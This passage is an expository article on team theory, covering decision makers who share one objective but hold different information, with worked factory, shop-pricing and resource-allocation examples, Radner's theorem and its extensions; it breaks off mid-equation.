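# Team theory: how members with one objective and different information should decide

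## What a team is and how the theory began

Team theory studies how several decision makers should act when they all want the same result but have different information and control different actions. The economist Jacob Marschak and the statistician Roy Radner developed it in the 1950s. They had firms and other organizations in mind, and engineers and computer scientists have since used the same model for sensors, control systems and software agents. The theory deals with which rules the members should agree on before they learn the facts of the case, and what information each of them should have.

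Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, uses the example of a firm that makes related products at separate factories. Each manager knows the costs of one factory, but the price the firm gets depends on what all the factories produce. A version with small numbers shows most of the basic ideas. The firm has two factories, north and south. Each week, running a factory costs either 2 or 6 with equal probability, and the two factories' costs are independent. Each manager knows only the local cost and must either run the factory for the week or leave it idle. The market pays 10 in total if one or both factories run, and nothing if neither does. Both managers care only about the firm's profit. The firm would do best to run just the cheaper factory each week, but neither manager can tell which one that is.

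### The five elements

The members of the team are the decision makers, numbered 1 to n. In the example there are two, the managers.

Each member i chooses a decision dᵢ from a set Dᵢ of permitted decisions. A manager's set has two entries, run and stay idle. No member can make another member's decision.

The state of the world, s, is everything uncertain that no member controls. In the example it is the pair of costs, so there are four possible states, each with probability 1/4. Member i sees only yᵢ = ηᵢ(s), where the information function ηᵢ picks out the part of the state that reaches that member. The north manager's function takes the pair (north cost, south cost) and returns the north cost. A fixed function can also describe what a member learns from a faulty instrument, because the instrument's error can count as part of s. The functions together, η = (η₁, …, ηₙ), make up the information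 structure, which specifies what each member knows when deciding.

All members share one payoff function, u(s, d₁, …, dₙ), which gives the value of the outcome for every state and every combination of decisions. Engineers often write the objective as a cost and minimize it, which changes only the sign.

The last element is communication. Before acting, members may tell one another some of what they have seen. If the north manager phones the south manager to report the north cost, the south manager's information function changes to return both costs. The call does not alter the costs or the profit that any pair of decisions would bring.

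Authors arrange this list in different ways. Marschak and Radner count communication as part of the information structure, so deciding who talks to whom amounts to choosing among different lists of functions η. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) follows this approach and calculates the best payoff for a team with no communication, a team in which everyone learns everything, and two arrangements in between. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), which is about teams of software agents, treats messages as a separate kind of action. Each round has two phases. The members first observe something and choose what to send, then revise their beliefs based on the messages that arrive before choosing the ordinary actions that change the world. This takes more notation, but it lets an analyst assign a penalty to each message and work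 out, round by round, whether sending it is worthwhile. *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) also lists five items, but in place of communication it has each member's model of how the state and the joint decisions produce consequences, which the payoff function u above already includes.

### The assumption of common prior beliefs

The five elements leave implicit the assumption that all members have the same prior beliefs. Arrow (1991), in *Jacob Marschak*, defines a team as an organization whose members have the same preferences and the same prior beliefs, but different information and different actions to choose. Prior beliefs are those held before anyone has observed anything, so all members attach the same probability p(s) to each state. The model allows their beliefs to differ after they make their observations, as they usually will. For example,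 a north manager who has just seen a cost of 2 knows something that the south manager does not.

If their prior beliefs differed, the members could share a payoff function and still disagree about which rules were best. Suppose each manager were convinced that costs at the other factory were nearly always low. Both would want the highest profit for the firm, but each would propose that the other factory do the work. The team would have no single expected payoff to maximize. Varaiya calls the common probability crucial to the theory for this reason, and he notes that many important questions about differing expectations cannot be posed within it. Pynadath and Tambe go somewhat further and assume that the whole model is common knowledge, meaning that every member believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on.

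### Choosing all the rules in advance

A decision rule δᵢ is a function from what member i knows, yᵢ, to what member i does, dᵢ, so that dᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ). The rule may depend only on yᵢ. This restriction, called informational feasibility, separates a team problem from an ordinary optimization problem. "Run the north factory when it is cheaper" would be an excellent rule, but the north manager cannot follow it without knowing the south cost.

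The team problem is to choose all the rules together, before anyone observes anything, so as to make the expected payoff as large as possible. Varaiya writes the quantity to be maximized as

Ω(η, δ) = Σₛ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s))).

In state s, member i sees ηᵢ(s) and uses the rule δᵢ to make a decision based on it. The decisions and the state together determine a payoff, and Ω is the sum of the payoffs across states, each weighted by that state's probability. A set of feasible rules is team-optimal if no other feasible set gives a higher Ω.

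Each manager sees one of two costs and decides whether to run, so each has four possible rules: always run, never run, run only when the cost is low, or run only when the cost is high. There are sixteen pairs of rules, few enough to check by hand. The natural choice is for each manager to run only when the local cost is low. When both costs are low, both factories run and the profit is 10 − 4 = 6. When exactly one cost is low, that factory runs alone and the profit is 8. When both are high, neither runs and the profit is 0. The four states are equally likely, so the average profit is (6 + 8 + 8 + 0)/4 = 5.5.

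If the north factory always runs and the south factory never does, the average cost of running the north factory is 4, so the average profit is 6. This pair and its mirror image, in which only the south factory runs, are the best of the sixteen pairs. The managers do better by ignoring what they know because, in this example, running exactly one factory matters more than running the cheap one.

The team can do better if the north manager phones the south manager each week to report the north cost. The north factory then runs when its cost is low, and the south factory runs when the north cost is high, so exactly one factory operates each week. Half the time it is the north factory at a cost of 2, for a profit of 8; otherwise it is the south factory, for an average profit of 6. The overall average is 7, which is as much as a single manager who knew both costs could earn. The call is therefore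 worth 1 per week. This gain is called the value of information, which is the rise in the best achievable expected payoff when the information structure improves, before subtracting the cost of the improvement.

A second call, from south to north, would be worth nothing. More generally, Thomas Marschak notes that an organization could collect everything its members know in one place and decide there, but much of the information it paid to transmit would go unused.

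Differences in information make the problem new. If all the members observed the same thing, one could treat them as a single decision maker, as Meshram (2021) points out in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*.

### Team-optimal and person-by-person optimal rules

Searching every combination of rules quickly becomes impractical. A member with ten possible observations and two possible decisions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, and two such members have over a million pairs of rules. Checking a proposed set of rules one member at a time is much easier. The set is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own rule.

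Every team-optimal set of rules passes this test, because any change one member could make alone is also a change the team could make. But a set can pass the test without being team-optimal. Suppose two members observe nothing and each choose A or B. The payoff is 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If the plan is for both to choose B, a member who switches to A alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The plan is therefore person-by-person optimal, but it is not team-optimal, because both choosing A would give 2. The team can reach that better plan only by changing both members' rules together.

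The same thing happens with the factories, where it is harder to spot. Return to the plan without a phone call in which each manager runs when the local cost is low, for an average of 5.5. Hold the south manager to that rule and consider the north manager's options:

| North cost | Expected profit if north runs | Expected profit if north stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |

The north manager should run at a cost of 2 and stay idle at a cost of 6, as the plan already prescribes. By symmetry, the same holds for the south manager. If each manager checks their own rule against the other's, neither will find a reason to change it, even though the firm earns half a unit less per week under this plan than it could.

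Varaiya calls rules "person-by-person satisfactory" where Radner's 1962 paper calls them "person-by-person maximal". Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, translates these ideas into game theory. A team is a Bayesian game (one in which players hold private information) where all the players have identical payoffs. Person-by-person optimal rules are a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone, and team-optimal rules are an equilibrium that is also Pareto efficient. Radner proved that for certain well-behaved payoffs, passing the one-at-a-time test is enough to make rules team-optimal. The A and B example falls outside his conditions. The theory assumes that the members, or someone designing the team, settle the rules jointly in advance, so it does not need to explain how two members would arrive at A without talking beforehand.

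### Static and dynamic teams

So far the information functions have depended only on the state of the world. Whether the north factory runs does not affect what the south manager knows. A team like this, in which no member's action affects what another member knows, is static.

Suppose instead that the south manager can see the north factory's chimney and decides an hour later. Now the south manager's information depends on the north manager's decision as well as on the costs, and the team is dynamic. Varaiya writes the information function in this case as yᵢ = ηᵢ(s, d⁻ⁱ), where d⁻ⁱ is the decisions of everyone except i. The north manager runs the north factory when its cost is low, and the south manager runs the south factory when there is no smoke. The firm earns 7 without a phone call, because the south manager can tell from the smoke whether the north factory is running.

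Dynamic teams need more careful definitions. If each manager waited to see the other's chimney, each decision would depend on the other, and there might be no consistent answer. Varaiya notes this ambiguity and refers to separate work on handling it. One way to avoid it is to fix the order in which the members act. According to Pynadath and Tambe, the original team problem was static and one-shot. They extend it by turning each component into a sequence over time, so that today's actions affect both tomorrow's state and what the members then observe.

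### What follows from sharing one payoff

Ui observes that people in a real organization differ in at least three ways: they control different actions, know different things and have different goals. Team theory keeps only the differences in actions and information, so it does not study bargaining or deceit. The north manager has no reason to lie about the north cost, or to hold out for a larger share of the profit before picking up the phone. As Groves wrote in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), standard team problems have no conflict of interest and so no problem of incentives. All the remaining difficulty arises because different members hold different pieces of the relevant information.

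A shared objective is a strong assumption for human organizations, and Ui describes it as a technical requirement that keeps the mathematics tractable. It is much more plausible when someone builds the members to serve one global goal. Groves and Radner imagine a systems engineer who has to run a set of production units automatically, with computers and channels of limited capacity. The engineer programs every computer to maximize the output of the whole system. The computers have no interests of their own, but none can have all the relevant information. Sensors at different sites fit this description equally well.

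The definition also requires little, and some researchers on teamwork would add to it. In one tradition, a team exists only when its members have formed a joint commitment and hold certain mutual beliefs about their task. Pynadath and Tambe deliberately leave these conditions out. They hold that mutual belief has no value in itself and is worth having only to the extent that it improves performance, which the model can measure. This seems right for evaluating a team, although it makes "team" a technical word that covers groups nobody would call a team in ordinary speech.

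Because the members share a payoff, extra information can never lower the best payoff the team can achieve. A member who learns something new can always ignore it, so the team can still use any set of rules it could use before. Meshram's version of the result, for static teams, is that a signal that depends on the state of the world cannot raise the team's lowest expected cost. The result concerns the payoff before paying for the information, so a firm may still be right to refuse an expensive report. It also ranks two information structures only when one gives every member at least as much information as the other. If the north manager learns more under a new arrangement and the south manager learns less, the ranking depends on the payoff function.

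In a game with conflicting interests the argument fails, because the other players also respond to what a player knows. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their two crops, with equal chances for each. Both dislike risk, so they would agree today to split whatever survives. If a forecaster first tells them both whose field the hail will hit, the farmer whose crop will survive has no reason to agree. Before hearing the forecast, both would therefore be better off without it. If the farmers were a team, the forecast would do no harm, because they could still split the crop. Ui cites several studies of games in which information can do harm, including one by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) in which better public information can reduce welfare.

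Randomizing does not help a team either. If a member tosses a private coin to choose between two rules while everyone else's rules stay fixed, the expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the two rules. Always using the better rule does at least as well. Repeating this for each member in turn removes all the coins without lowering the expected payoff. Meshram proves the result for static teams and extends it to random signals that several members share, provided the signals are independent of the state of the world. A coordinator who only randomizes the members' actions therefore does not help a team, but someone who has seen their observations and sends them a common message may well help.

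Randomness can help, however, when a team has an opponent, because it makes the team hard to predict. Meshram gives an example with two opposing teams in which it does. Randomness can also help when all the members have to follow the same rule. If a job needs exactly one of two people and both must get the same instructions, telling both to do it or both to leave it always fails, but telling each to toss a coin works half the time. The usual team problem lets each member follow a different rule.

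### The origins of the theory, to 1972

Marschak, who was born in Kiev in 1898, reached the subject late in his career. His first published paper, in 1923, was about whether a socialist economy could plan rationally. Arrow remarks that team theory later gave a precise meaning to "informational decentralization", an idea central to that dispute. Marschak directed the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics at the University of Chicago from 1943 to 1948. He then turned to more abstract work, excited by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's treatment of expected utility, Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, and the work on subjective probability that Leonard J. Savage and others were doing at the Commission. He came to value information by the extra benefit from its best use. His interest in communication and its limits then led him to teams, which Arrow describes as a simplification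 of game theory.

Marschak first presented the idea in French, at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and published it in English two years later. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) gave the subject its name in the journals. Marschak traced the new work on organizations to the economic theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory, and Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Statisticians already thought of a decision as a rule that turns observations into actions. Game theorists had a way to describe outcomes that depend on several people's choices, and Shannon had shown how to calculate the limits of a communication channel. Marschak also credited the Office of Naval Research, especially its Logistics Branch, with encouraging the research. He called the team "a particularly simple form of organization" and considered studying it a first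 step in a large task.

Radner supplied much of the mathematics. He joined the Cowles Commission as a research assistant in 1951, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2015), and received his doctorate in mathematical statistics from Chicago in 1956. Savage supervised his thesis, *Team Decision Functions*. A 77-page discussion paper by Radner and Marschak (1955), *Team Decision Problems*, circulated before he finished the thesis, and the journal version appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. Marschak and Radner (1958) circulated a draft of the second chapter of their joint book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, which Yale University Press published in 1972.

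In an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) places team theory between individual decision making under uncertainty and game theory. Team theory covers many people with one aim, whereas a lone decision maker has nobody to coordinate with and players in a game generally want different things. In his account, the theory also covers how to divide up the decisions and the information.

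Applications came slowly. In the year the book was published, Varaiya found only two regularly cited applied papers, one about airline reservations and the other about a sales organization. He suspected that computation was part of the reason. Finding the best rules for a team seemed to take considerably more work than finding them for a single decision maker with all the information, so a designer would use a team only where physical or institutional constraints ruled out central control.

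## Two managers who must adapt to local conditions and to each other

The factory managers could only run their factories or leave them idle. Managers also decide amounts, such as how much to charge or how many people to hire. The standard model for these decisions is the quadratic team, whose payoff or cost is a quadratic function of the members' actions and the state of the world. *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions* (Kriebel, 1968) used it to evaluate information within organizations. Quadratic teams are also unusually easy to solve. According to *A Decentralized Team Decision Problem with an Exponential Cost Criterion* (Speyer, Marcus and Krainak, 1980), a quadratic cost was until then the only kind known to give decentralized decision rules as explicit formulas.

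Suppose a chain has two shops that sell the same product, and each shop's manager sets the local price. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two prices, measured as amounts above or below the usual price. Let x₁ and x₂ be the prices that would best suit each shop's customers, measured in the same way. The members are the two managers, and manager i's decision is aᵢ, which can be any number. At first each manager sees only the local xᵢ, and there is no communication. The common objective is to minimize the expected value of the cost

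(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + c(a₁ − a₂)².

The first two terms penalize prices that do not suit local customers. The last term penalizes a difference between the two shops' prices, which might annoy people who visit both, and c ≥ 0 sets how much that difference matters. The state of the world is the pair (x₁, x₂). Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Joint normality matters here only because it gives a manager who sees x₁ a simple best forecast of x₂, r·x₁.

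### Finding the rules

Hold manager 2's rule fixed and consider manager 1 after seeing x₁. The best price makes the derivative of the expected cost with respect to a₁ equal to zero:

2(a₁ − x₁) + 2c(a₁ − E[a₂ | x₁]) = 0, or (1 + c)a₁ = x₁ + cE[a₂ | x₁].

Here E[a₂ | x₁] is manager 1's forecast of the other shop's price. Manager 1 should therefore charge a weighted average of the price that suits local customers, with weight 1/(1 + c), and this forecast, with weight c/(1 + c).

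This does not yet give a rule, because the forecast depends on manager 2's rule. Manager 2's rule depends in turn on a forecast of manager 1's price, and so on without end. The usual way out is to guess the form of the answer and check it. Suppose both managers use aᵢ = k·xᵢ for some number k. Manager 1's forecast of a₂ is then k·r·x₁, and the condition becomes (1 + c)k·x₁ = x₁ + c·k·r·x₁. This holds for every x₁ if k = 1/(1 + c(1 − r)), so the rules are

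aᵢ = xᵢ / (1 + c(1 − r)).

When c = 0, price differences between the shops cost nothing, and each manager matches local conditions exactly. The managers also do this when r = 1, whatever c is, because both shops then need the same price and both managers know it. When c = 1 and r = 0, each manager changes the price by only half as much as local conditions warrant.

### Holding back when the other manager cannot see

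If each manager can see both x₁ and x₂, neither has to forecast anything. The two conditions for the best prices become simultaneous equations, with the solution a₁ = ((1 + c)x₁ + c·x₂)/(1 + 2c), and the formula for a₂ is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. With c = 1, manager 1 raises the price by 2/3 for each unit of x₁. The increase was 1/2 when manager 2 could not see x₁ and the two local conditions were unrelated.

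Manager 1 responds less to a rise in x₁ when manager 2 cannot see it, because the second shop's price then stays where it was and the gap between the shops widens by the full amount manager 1 adds. When both managers see x₁ rise by one unit, manager 1 adds 2/3 to the first shop's price and manager 2 adds 1/3 to the second's, so the gap widens by only 1/3.

Correlation weakens this effect but does not remove it. On average over the possible values of x₂, a fully informed manager 1 responds to x₁ at the rate (1 + c + cr)/(1 + 2c), which is more than 1/(1 + c(1 − r)) whenever c is positive and r lies strictly between −1 and 1.

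Holding back reduces the loss considerably. With c = 1 and r = 0, managers who set aᵢ = xᵢ, without holding back, would lose nothing from unsuitable prices but would lose 2 on average from the gap between the shops' prices. Managers who learned nothing and kept to the usual price would also lose 2 on average.

### What each message is worth

Keep c = 1 and r = 0, and compare four information structures.

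If neither manager sees anything, each can only choose a constant, and the best constant is 0. Each shop misses its ideal price by xᵢ, whose square averages 1, so the expected cost is 2.

If each manager sees only the local xᵢ, the rule is aᵢ = xᵢ/2. Each shop's action then differs from xᵢ by xᵢ/2, for an average loss of 1/4 per shop. The gap between the shops' actions is (x₁ − x₂)/2, whose square averages 1/2. The average total loss is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.

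With one-way communication, manager 1 reports x₁ to manager 2 before they set prices. Manager 2 knows manager 1's rule and can work out a₁ exactly, so manager 2's condition is 2a₂ = x₂ + a₁. Manager 1 still knows nothing about x₂ and expects a₂ to be a₁/2. Manager 1's condition is therefore 2a₁ = x₁ + a₁/2, which gives a₁ = 2x₁/3 and a₂ = x₁/3 + x₂/2. The average loss is 1/9 from the first shop's miss, 1/9 + 1/4 from the second shop's miss, and 1/9 + 1/4 from the gap between the two prices, for a total of 5/6.

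With full communication, both managers use the fully informed rules. The two misses and the gap each equal a third of the difference between x₁ and x₂, ignoring sign. Each adds 2/9 to the average loss, for a total of 2/3.

| What the managers know | Manager 1's price | Manager 2's price | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Own conditions only | x₁/2 | x₂/2 | 1 |
| Own conditions, and manager 2 also knows x₁ | 2x₁/3 | x₁/3 + x₂/2 | 5/6 |
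| Both conditions | (2x₁ + x₂)/3 | (x₁ + 2x₂)/3 | 2/3 |

Seeing local conditions is worth 1 to the team, or 1/2 for each manager. Each message is worth 1/6. A chain choosing which channels to build would compare each channel's value with its cost.

The second message is worth exactly as much as the first, unlike in the factory example, where a second phone call was worth nothing once the first had been made. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent and the cost is quadratic, the team's problem splits into two separate problems: how both shops should respond to x₁ and how both should respond to x₂. A report of x₁ improves the response to x₁ and does not affect the response to x₂.

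In the table, when r = 0, the lowest expected cost equals 2 minus the sum of the two managers' responses to their own conditions. With one-way communication, for example, it is 2 − 2/3 − 1/2 = 5/6. The whole value of a message therefore equals the increase in its sender's response, although only the receiver learns anything from it.

The same shortcut gives the values for any c. A manager's local observation is worth 1/(1 + c) without being reported, and reporting it adds c²/((1 + c)(1 + 2c)). If c = 0.1, the observation is worth about 0.91 and the report less than 0.01. If c = 10, the observation is worth 0.09 and the report 0.43. When it is very important for the shops to have similar prices, a manager's observation is therefore of little use unless the other manager hears about it.

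Correlation also changes the value of communication. With c = 1, the two messages together save 2(1 − r²)/(3(2 − r)). The saving is 1/3 at both r = 0 and r = 1/2, but falls to about 0.12 at r = 0.9. It is zero at r = 1 and r = −1 because each manager can already work out the other's conditions.

### Whether other rules could do better

The argument so far has two gaps. The linear rule was a guess, and a curved rule might satisfy the same conditions. The conditions also test each manager's rule separately, and the factory managers passed that kind of test even though they earned 5.5 and could have earned 6.

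For the two shops, a direct calculation closes both gaps. Start from the linear rules and let each manager depart from them in any way at all, adding e₁(x₁) to the first price and e₂(x₂) to the second. Multiplying out the squares gives the change in cost. Part of it is 2[(1 + c)a₁ − x₁ − c·a₂]e₁, together with the matching term for manager 2. Once x₁ is known, e₁ is a fixed number, and manager 1's first-order condition makes the bracket average zero. The same holds for manager 2, so these terms vanish from the expected cost. What remains is the average of

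e₁² + e₂² + c(e₁ − e₂)².

This increase is never negative, and it is zero only if the managers follow the rules exactly. The linear rules therefore beat every other pair, including nonlinear ones and pairs in which both managers change at once. The formula also shows how much a mistaken rule adds to the expected cost. If both managers used the fully informed response of 2/3 when neither could see the other's conditions, each would add xᵢ/6 too much, and with c = 1 and r = 0 the expected cost would rise by 1/9.

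Başar (1975), in *Equilibrium Solutions in Two-Person Quadratic Decision Problems with Static Information Structures*, uses the endless chain of forecasts to prove that there is only one solution. The proof starts with any rule for manager 2, finds manager 1's best response, then manager 2's best response to that, and so on. Taking forecasts never increases the average difference between two rules, and each manager gives the forecast a weight of c/(1 + c), which is less than 1. Each round therefore brings any two starting points closer together, so all starting points converge to the same pair of rules.

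For instance, suppose c = 1, r = 1/2, and manager 2 starts by ignoring x₂. Manager 1's best response is 0.5x₁. Manager 2 then moves to 0.625x₂, manager 1 to 0.656x₁, and manager 2 to 0.664x₂, so the coefficients approach the correct value of 2/3. Unlike the factory managers, the shop managers cannot get stuck by improving one rule at a time.

Başar's argument works for any probability distribution with finite variances, and it extends to some pairs of decision makers with different quadratic costs. Normality is needed only for the rules to be straight lines. If the best forecast of x₂ were a curved function of x₁, the best pricing rule would be curved too.

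### Radner's theorem

Radner's 1962 paper established how far this reasoning extends beyond two managers and quadratic costs. In the version that Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, give for costs, the theorem concerns a static team and a particular set of decision rules for it. The rules are team-optimal if four conditions hold:

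- In almost every state of the world, the cost is a convex and differentiable function of all the members' actions together.
- The expected cost cannot fall without limit.
- The rules are *stationary*, which means that their expected cost is finite and that they satisfy every member's first-order condition at almost every observation.
- The expected cost is *locally finite* at these rules, which roughly means that it stays finite when members change their rules slightly.

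A cost is convex if a weighted average of two combinations of actions never costs more than the same weighted average of their costs. For example, if one combination costs 4 and another costs 8, the combination halfway between them costs at most 6. If the cost is strictly convex, meaning that averaging two different combinations always costs less than the average of their costs, the team-optimal rules are also unique.

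The cost must be convex in all the actions together. If the chain wanted its shops to charge different prices, with c = −3/4 and r = 0, each manager would still have a best response to the other, and the rules aᵢ = 4xᵢ would be person-by-person optimal, at an expected cost of −6. But if the managers agreed to charge 10 above the usual price at one shop and 10 below at the other, whatever they saw, the expected cost would be −98, and moving the prices further apart would lower it without limit.

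The proof compares the stationary rules with any other set of rules whose expected cost is finite. Call the stationary rules δ and the alternative δ′, and let the team move gradually from one to the other. At stage t, between 0 and 1, member i takes the action

δᵢ(yᵢ) + t[δ′ᵢ(yᵢ) − δᵢ(yᵢ)].

This rule is feasible because it depends only on what member i knows. Let F(t) be the expected cost at stage t. We need to show that F(1) is at least F(0).

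In each state of the world, the members' actions move along a straight line as t increases. The cost is convex along that line, and an average of convex functions is convex, so F is convex. For a smooth cost, the slope of F at t = 0 is the sum of one contribution from each member. Member i's contribution is the average of the product of the marginal cost of that member's action and the change δ′ᵢ(yᵢ) − δᵢ(yᵢ). Given yᵢ, the change is a fixed number and the marginal cost averages zero by the first-order condition, so every contribution is zero. Since F is convex and its slope at t = 0 is zero, it never falls below its value there, and the alternative rules have an average cost at least as high as that of the stationary ones.

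Convexity matters most in that last step, where it extends a statement about small changes to all changes. It also helps in finding the slope. Because F is built from convex functions, average costs per unit of change fall steadily as the change shrinks, which justifies taking the derivative inside the expectation. Sanjari and Yüksel use convexity this way in their extension of the theorem.

The static structure matters earlier in the argument, because it keeps each member's observation fixed while everyone's actions change. Otherwise the actions need not move along a straight line. Suppose manager 2 saw manager 1's price and answered with its square. If manager 1 switched from a price of 0 to a price of 2, manager 2's price would go from 0 to 4, but at manager 1's halfway price of 1 it would be 1, not 2. Ho and Chu give the general version in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures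 in Optimal Control Problems* (1972). When one member's action affects what later members know, the first-order condition gains extra terms that depend on the later members' rules, which have yet to be found. The expected cost may also no longer be convex in the rules, even if it is quadratic in the actions, and then linear rules may not be best.

In the quadratic normal case the theorem has a more specific form. Ui writes the payoff as −a′Qa + 2θ′a, where a is the list of actions, Q is a fixed table of numbers and θ is a list of uncertain quantities. Q must be positive definite, meaning that a′Qa is positive unless every action is zero. If the observations and θ are jointly normal, the best rules are unique and linear, and they satisfy

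Σⱼ qᵢⱼE[aⱼ | yᵢ] = E[θᵢ | yᵢ]

for every member i. For the two shops, the diagonal entries of Q are 1 + c, the others are −c, and θᵢ is xᵢ, which gives back the managers' first-order condition. Ho and Chu show that inserting linear rules turns these conditions into ordinary linear equations with exactly one solution. A team of ten members who each see one normally distributed number with mean zero therefore has to solve ten equations for ten response rates, although each member has infinitely many rules to choose from.

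For other static teams, the theorem can confirm that a candidate rule is optimal, but it does not guarantee that an optimal rule exists. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) proves that optimal rules exist in a class of static teams whose members' observations are independent of one another once the state is known. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems* (Saldi, 2023) proves a similar result for static teams whose members share some of their observations.

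### Costs that may be infinite

Local finiteness is the least intuitive of Radner's conditions and the hardest to check. It requires that if a change to the members' rules leaves the expected cost finite, the expected cost also stays finite when each member makes a small enough fraction of that change, in either direction, even if the fractions differ between members. Radner needed this to calculate the slope of the expected cost with respect to one member's rule at a time.

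A rule can be the best one and still fail the test. Suppose a single decision maker sees a normally distributed number y and chooses a, at a cost of eᵃ − a. This cost is convex and has its minimum of 1 at a = 0, so the best rule is always to choose 0. Changing the rule to a = −|y|³ gives a higher but finite expected cost. A step in the opposite direction, to a = h|y|³ with h positive, makes the expected cost infinite however small h is, because e^(h|y|³) grows faster than the normal density shrinks. The expected cost is therefore not locally finite at the best rule, and Radner's theorem cannot be used to show that the rule is best.

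Speyer and colleagues studied teams whose cost is the exponential of a quadratic function, which penalizes large errors far more heavily than the quadratic itself. They found linear rules that satisfied every member's first-order condition, but they could check local finiteness only among rules that are linear apart from a constant. They therefore proved that their rules were the best of that kind, but could only speculate that no nonlinear rule would do better.

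Two years later, Krainak, Speyer and Marcus (1982) settled the question in *Static team problems* by relaxing Radner's hypotheses. They kept the convex, differentiable cost, the lower limit on expected cost and the stationary rules, but replaced local finiteness with a new condition. For every alternative set of rules with a finite expected cost, each member's marginal cost at the stationary rules, multiplied by that member's change of action, must have a finite average. These averages are the contributions to the slope in Radner's proof, so the new condition assumes little more than the proof uses. In the example with eᵃ − a, the marginal cost at a = 0 is always zero, so the condition holds. Ui notes that any rules meeting Radner's condition also meet the new one.

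Krainak and his coauthors used the relaxed theorem to show that the linear rules for the exponential cost are the best of all rules when the state and observations are jointly normal. For the shop managers, let the new cost be exp(s·C), where C is the old cost with c = 1 and r = 0, and s sets how heavily large errors count. With s = 1/2, the expected cost is infinite if the managers see nothing. If each sees local conditions, the best response rate is about 0.42, compared with 0.5 under the original cost, and the expected cost is about 2.2. Once s reaches 3/4, the expected cost is infinite under any rules, even if the managers tell each other everything. Speyer and colleagues found the same kind of limit in their examples and related it to the uncertainty threshold principle from control engineering, under which a problem may have no solution if some parameters of the system are too large.

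Yüksel and Saldi (2016) give two more variants in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*. The first replaces stationarity with the condition that expected cost has no negative slope toward any alternative set of rules. This is more general, but requires checking every alternative with a finite expected cost. The second applies when all the permitted rules have finite expected costs and belong to a suitable space of functions, such as those whose squares have a finite average. It is then enough that each member's expected marginal cost, as a function of what that member knows, belongs to the same space. This variant suits quadratic costs well because their marginal costs are linear in the actions.

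All these results assume a finite number of members. Suppose the chain had infinitely many shops with independent local conditions, and the managers wanted to minimize the average over all shops of (aᵢ − xᵢ)² + c(aᵢ − ā)², where ā is the average price. One shop's price would have no effect on that average cost. Even a plan in which every manager always charged 1,000 above the usual price would be person-by-person optimal, because no manager could improve matters alone. Sanjari and Yüksel instead solve the team with N members, let N grow, and give conditions under which the limit is optimal for the infinite team. In this example, the best rule for N shops is aᵢ = xᵢ/(1 + c(1 − 1/N)), which approaches xᵢ/(1 + c).

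## Resource managers who know only their own stock

The shop managers could charge any price they liked, but a manager of a physical stock cannot hand over more than there is. When a product needs its ingredients in fixed proportions, any surplus of one ingredient is wasted. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, solved a small team problem with both features.

The members are n managers, each responsible for one resource. Manager i has xᵢ units and decides how many of them, x′ᵢ, to contribute to joint production. Managers see only their own stocks, and they do not communicate. Each unit of the joint product needs one unit of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution. Whatever a manager keeps back goes to another use, private to that resource, where it is worth wᵢ a unit. The team counts both kinds of value, so the common payoff is

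min(x′₁, …, x′ₙ) + w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ).

The state of the world is the list of stocks. Arrow assumes that the stocks are independent and that everyone knows their distributions, so a manager learns nothing about the other stocks from their own.

A unit of joint output is worth 1 and uses up resources that would be worth w₁ + … + wₙ in private use. If that sum is 1 or more, the team might as well give up joint production, so Arrow assumes it is less than 1. With full information, every manager would then contribute an amount equal to the smallest stock, but managers who know only their own stock can't follow that rule.

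### Why the best rule is a common ceiling

Hold everyone else's rules fixed and consider manager 1. Let z be the smallest of the other managers' contributions, which manager 1 does not know. If manager 1 is contributing a units, a little more raises output only if z is larger than a. The expected gain per extra unit is therefore

Prob(z > a) − w₁.

This gain shrinks as a grows. Manager 1 should keep contributing until it reaches zero or the stock runs out. The point at which it reaches zero does not depend on x₁, because x₁ carries no information about z. The best rule is therefore to contribute everything up to some fixed ceiling c₁:

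x′₁ = min(c₁, x₁).

The same argument applies to every manager, so the team has to choose n numbers instead of n functions.

The managers' ceilings must also be equal. Output can never exceed the lowest ceiling, so a manager with a higher one would sometimes contribute units that could not add to output. Lowering that ceiling to match the lowest frees those units for private use without reducing output.

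Only the common ceiling x* remains to be found. Write Pᵢ(x) for the probability that manager i has more than x. If the team raises the ceiling slightly, output rises only when every manager has more than x*, which has probability P₁(x*) × … × Pₙ(x*) because the stocks are independent. But each manager with more than x* gives up some private use, whether or not the others can match the contribution. At the best ceiling the two effects balance:

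P₁(x*) × … × Pₙ(x*) = w₁P₁(x*) + … + wₙPₙ(x*).

Dividing both sides by the product on the left shows that a solution exists. The left side becomes 1. When the ceiling is zero, the right side equals w₁ + … + wₙ, which is less than 1. The right side grows without limit as the ceiling approaches the largest amount that every manager could have, so it must equal 1 somewhere in between, and in ordinary cases it does so only once.

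Suppose one manager has flour and the other has butter, each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and both private uses are worth 1/4 a unit. Then Pᵢ(x) = 1 − x and the equation is

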